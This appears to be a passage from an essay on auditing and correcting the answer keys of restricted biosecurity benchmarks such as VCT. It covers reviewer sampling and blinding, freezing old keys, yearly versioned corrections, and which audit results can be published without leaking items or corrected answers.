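Specialists with the right knowledge and clearance have little time. If two specialists each spend 45 minutes on every item, 150 items take 225 combined hours, while the full 300-item test would take 450. The owner could save more time by flagging fewer items, but should cut the unflagged sample last, because it is the only check on errors that the models share with the key. HPCT and WCB have about 100 items each, so two specialists could review either test in full in about 150 combined hours, and sampling is hardly worthwhile.

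Blinding is difficult in a small field. VCT's questions came from 68 virologists, and a reviewer may recognise a colleague's favourite problem or know who edited it. The owner should exclude anyone who wrote or reviewed the item, ask the remaining reviewers whether they recognise it, and check whether the verdicts of those who do differ from the rest. A specialist from a neighbouring field may know slightly less about the technique but is less likely to have learned the same habits as the author. Even a reviewer who recognises an item may not remember its key, so leaving the answers unlabelled still helps. Audits of public tests don't always exclude authors. An original author of AIR-Bench, a safety test, rechecked its questions for Truong and colleagues.

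The owner can meet the third objection, that changing the key breaks comparisons over time, by freezing the old key and scoring every new model on both. Older models also need scores on the new key, and if the owner can no longer run them, it has to rescore their stored answers. On a multiple-response test, the owner needs to store only the letters each model selected, which are far less hazardous than its explanations. If the owner has reworded or replaced an item, stored answers to it no longer apply, and the fairest comparison uses only the items that both releases share.

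Truong and colleagues advise updating the panel every quarter as new models appear. A test's owner could look for new disagreements that often but release corrections once a year, under a new version number, because frequent small revisions would be confusing.

### What the owner can publish

SecureBio already describes the format of its tests and the settings it used without publishing any questions. It also commits in its principles to stating whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. It could likewise state whether corrections to an answer key change any conclusion in an earlier report.

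| Safe to publish | Keep private |
|---|---|
| The flagging rule, with the date on which the owner fixed it | The text of the items |
| The models on the panel | Each model's answers to individual items |
| How many items the owner flagged, sampled, rekeyed and deleted | Which items those were |
| The number of reviewers, their fields and how far they agreed | Their notes and explanations |
| The estimated number of wrong keys, with its range | The disputed statements |
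| Every model's score and the expert baseline on both keys | Scores on very small groups of items |

Publishing scores on both keys could expose a corrected answer. If the owner changes the answer to only one item, the difference between a model's two scores shows whether its response to that item gained or lost a point. A developer that knew which item had changed could work out the new answer. Correcting several items at once makes this much harder, which is another reason for yearly releases.

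Counts of wrong keys by topic need similar care. If only three items on a 100-item test concern a particular technique, reporting a wrong key among them would let a developer narrow the search to those three. Totals for the whole test are safer and still let readers judge how reliable the scores are.
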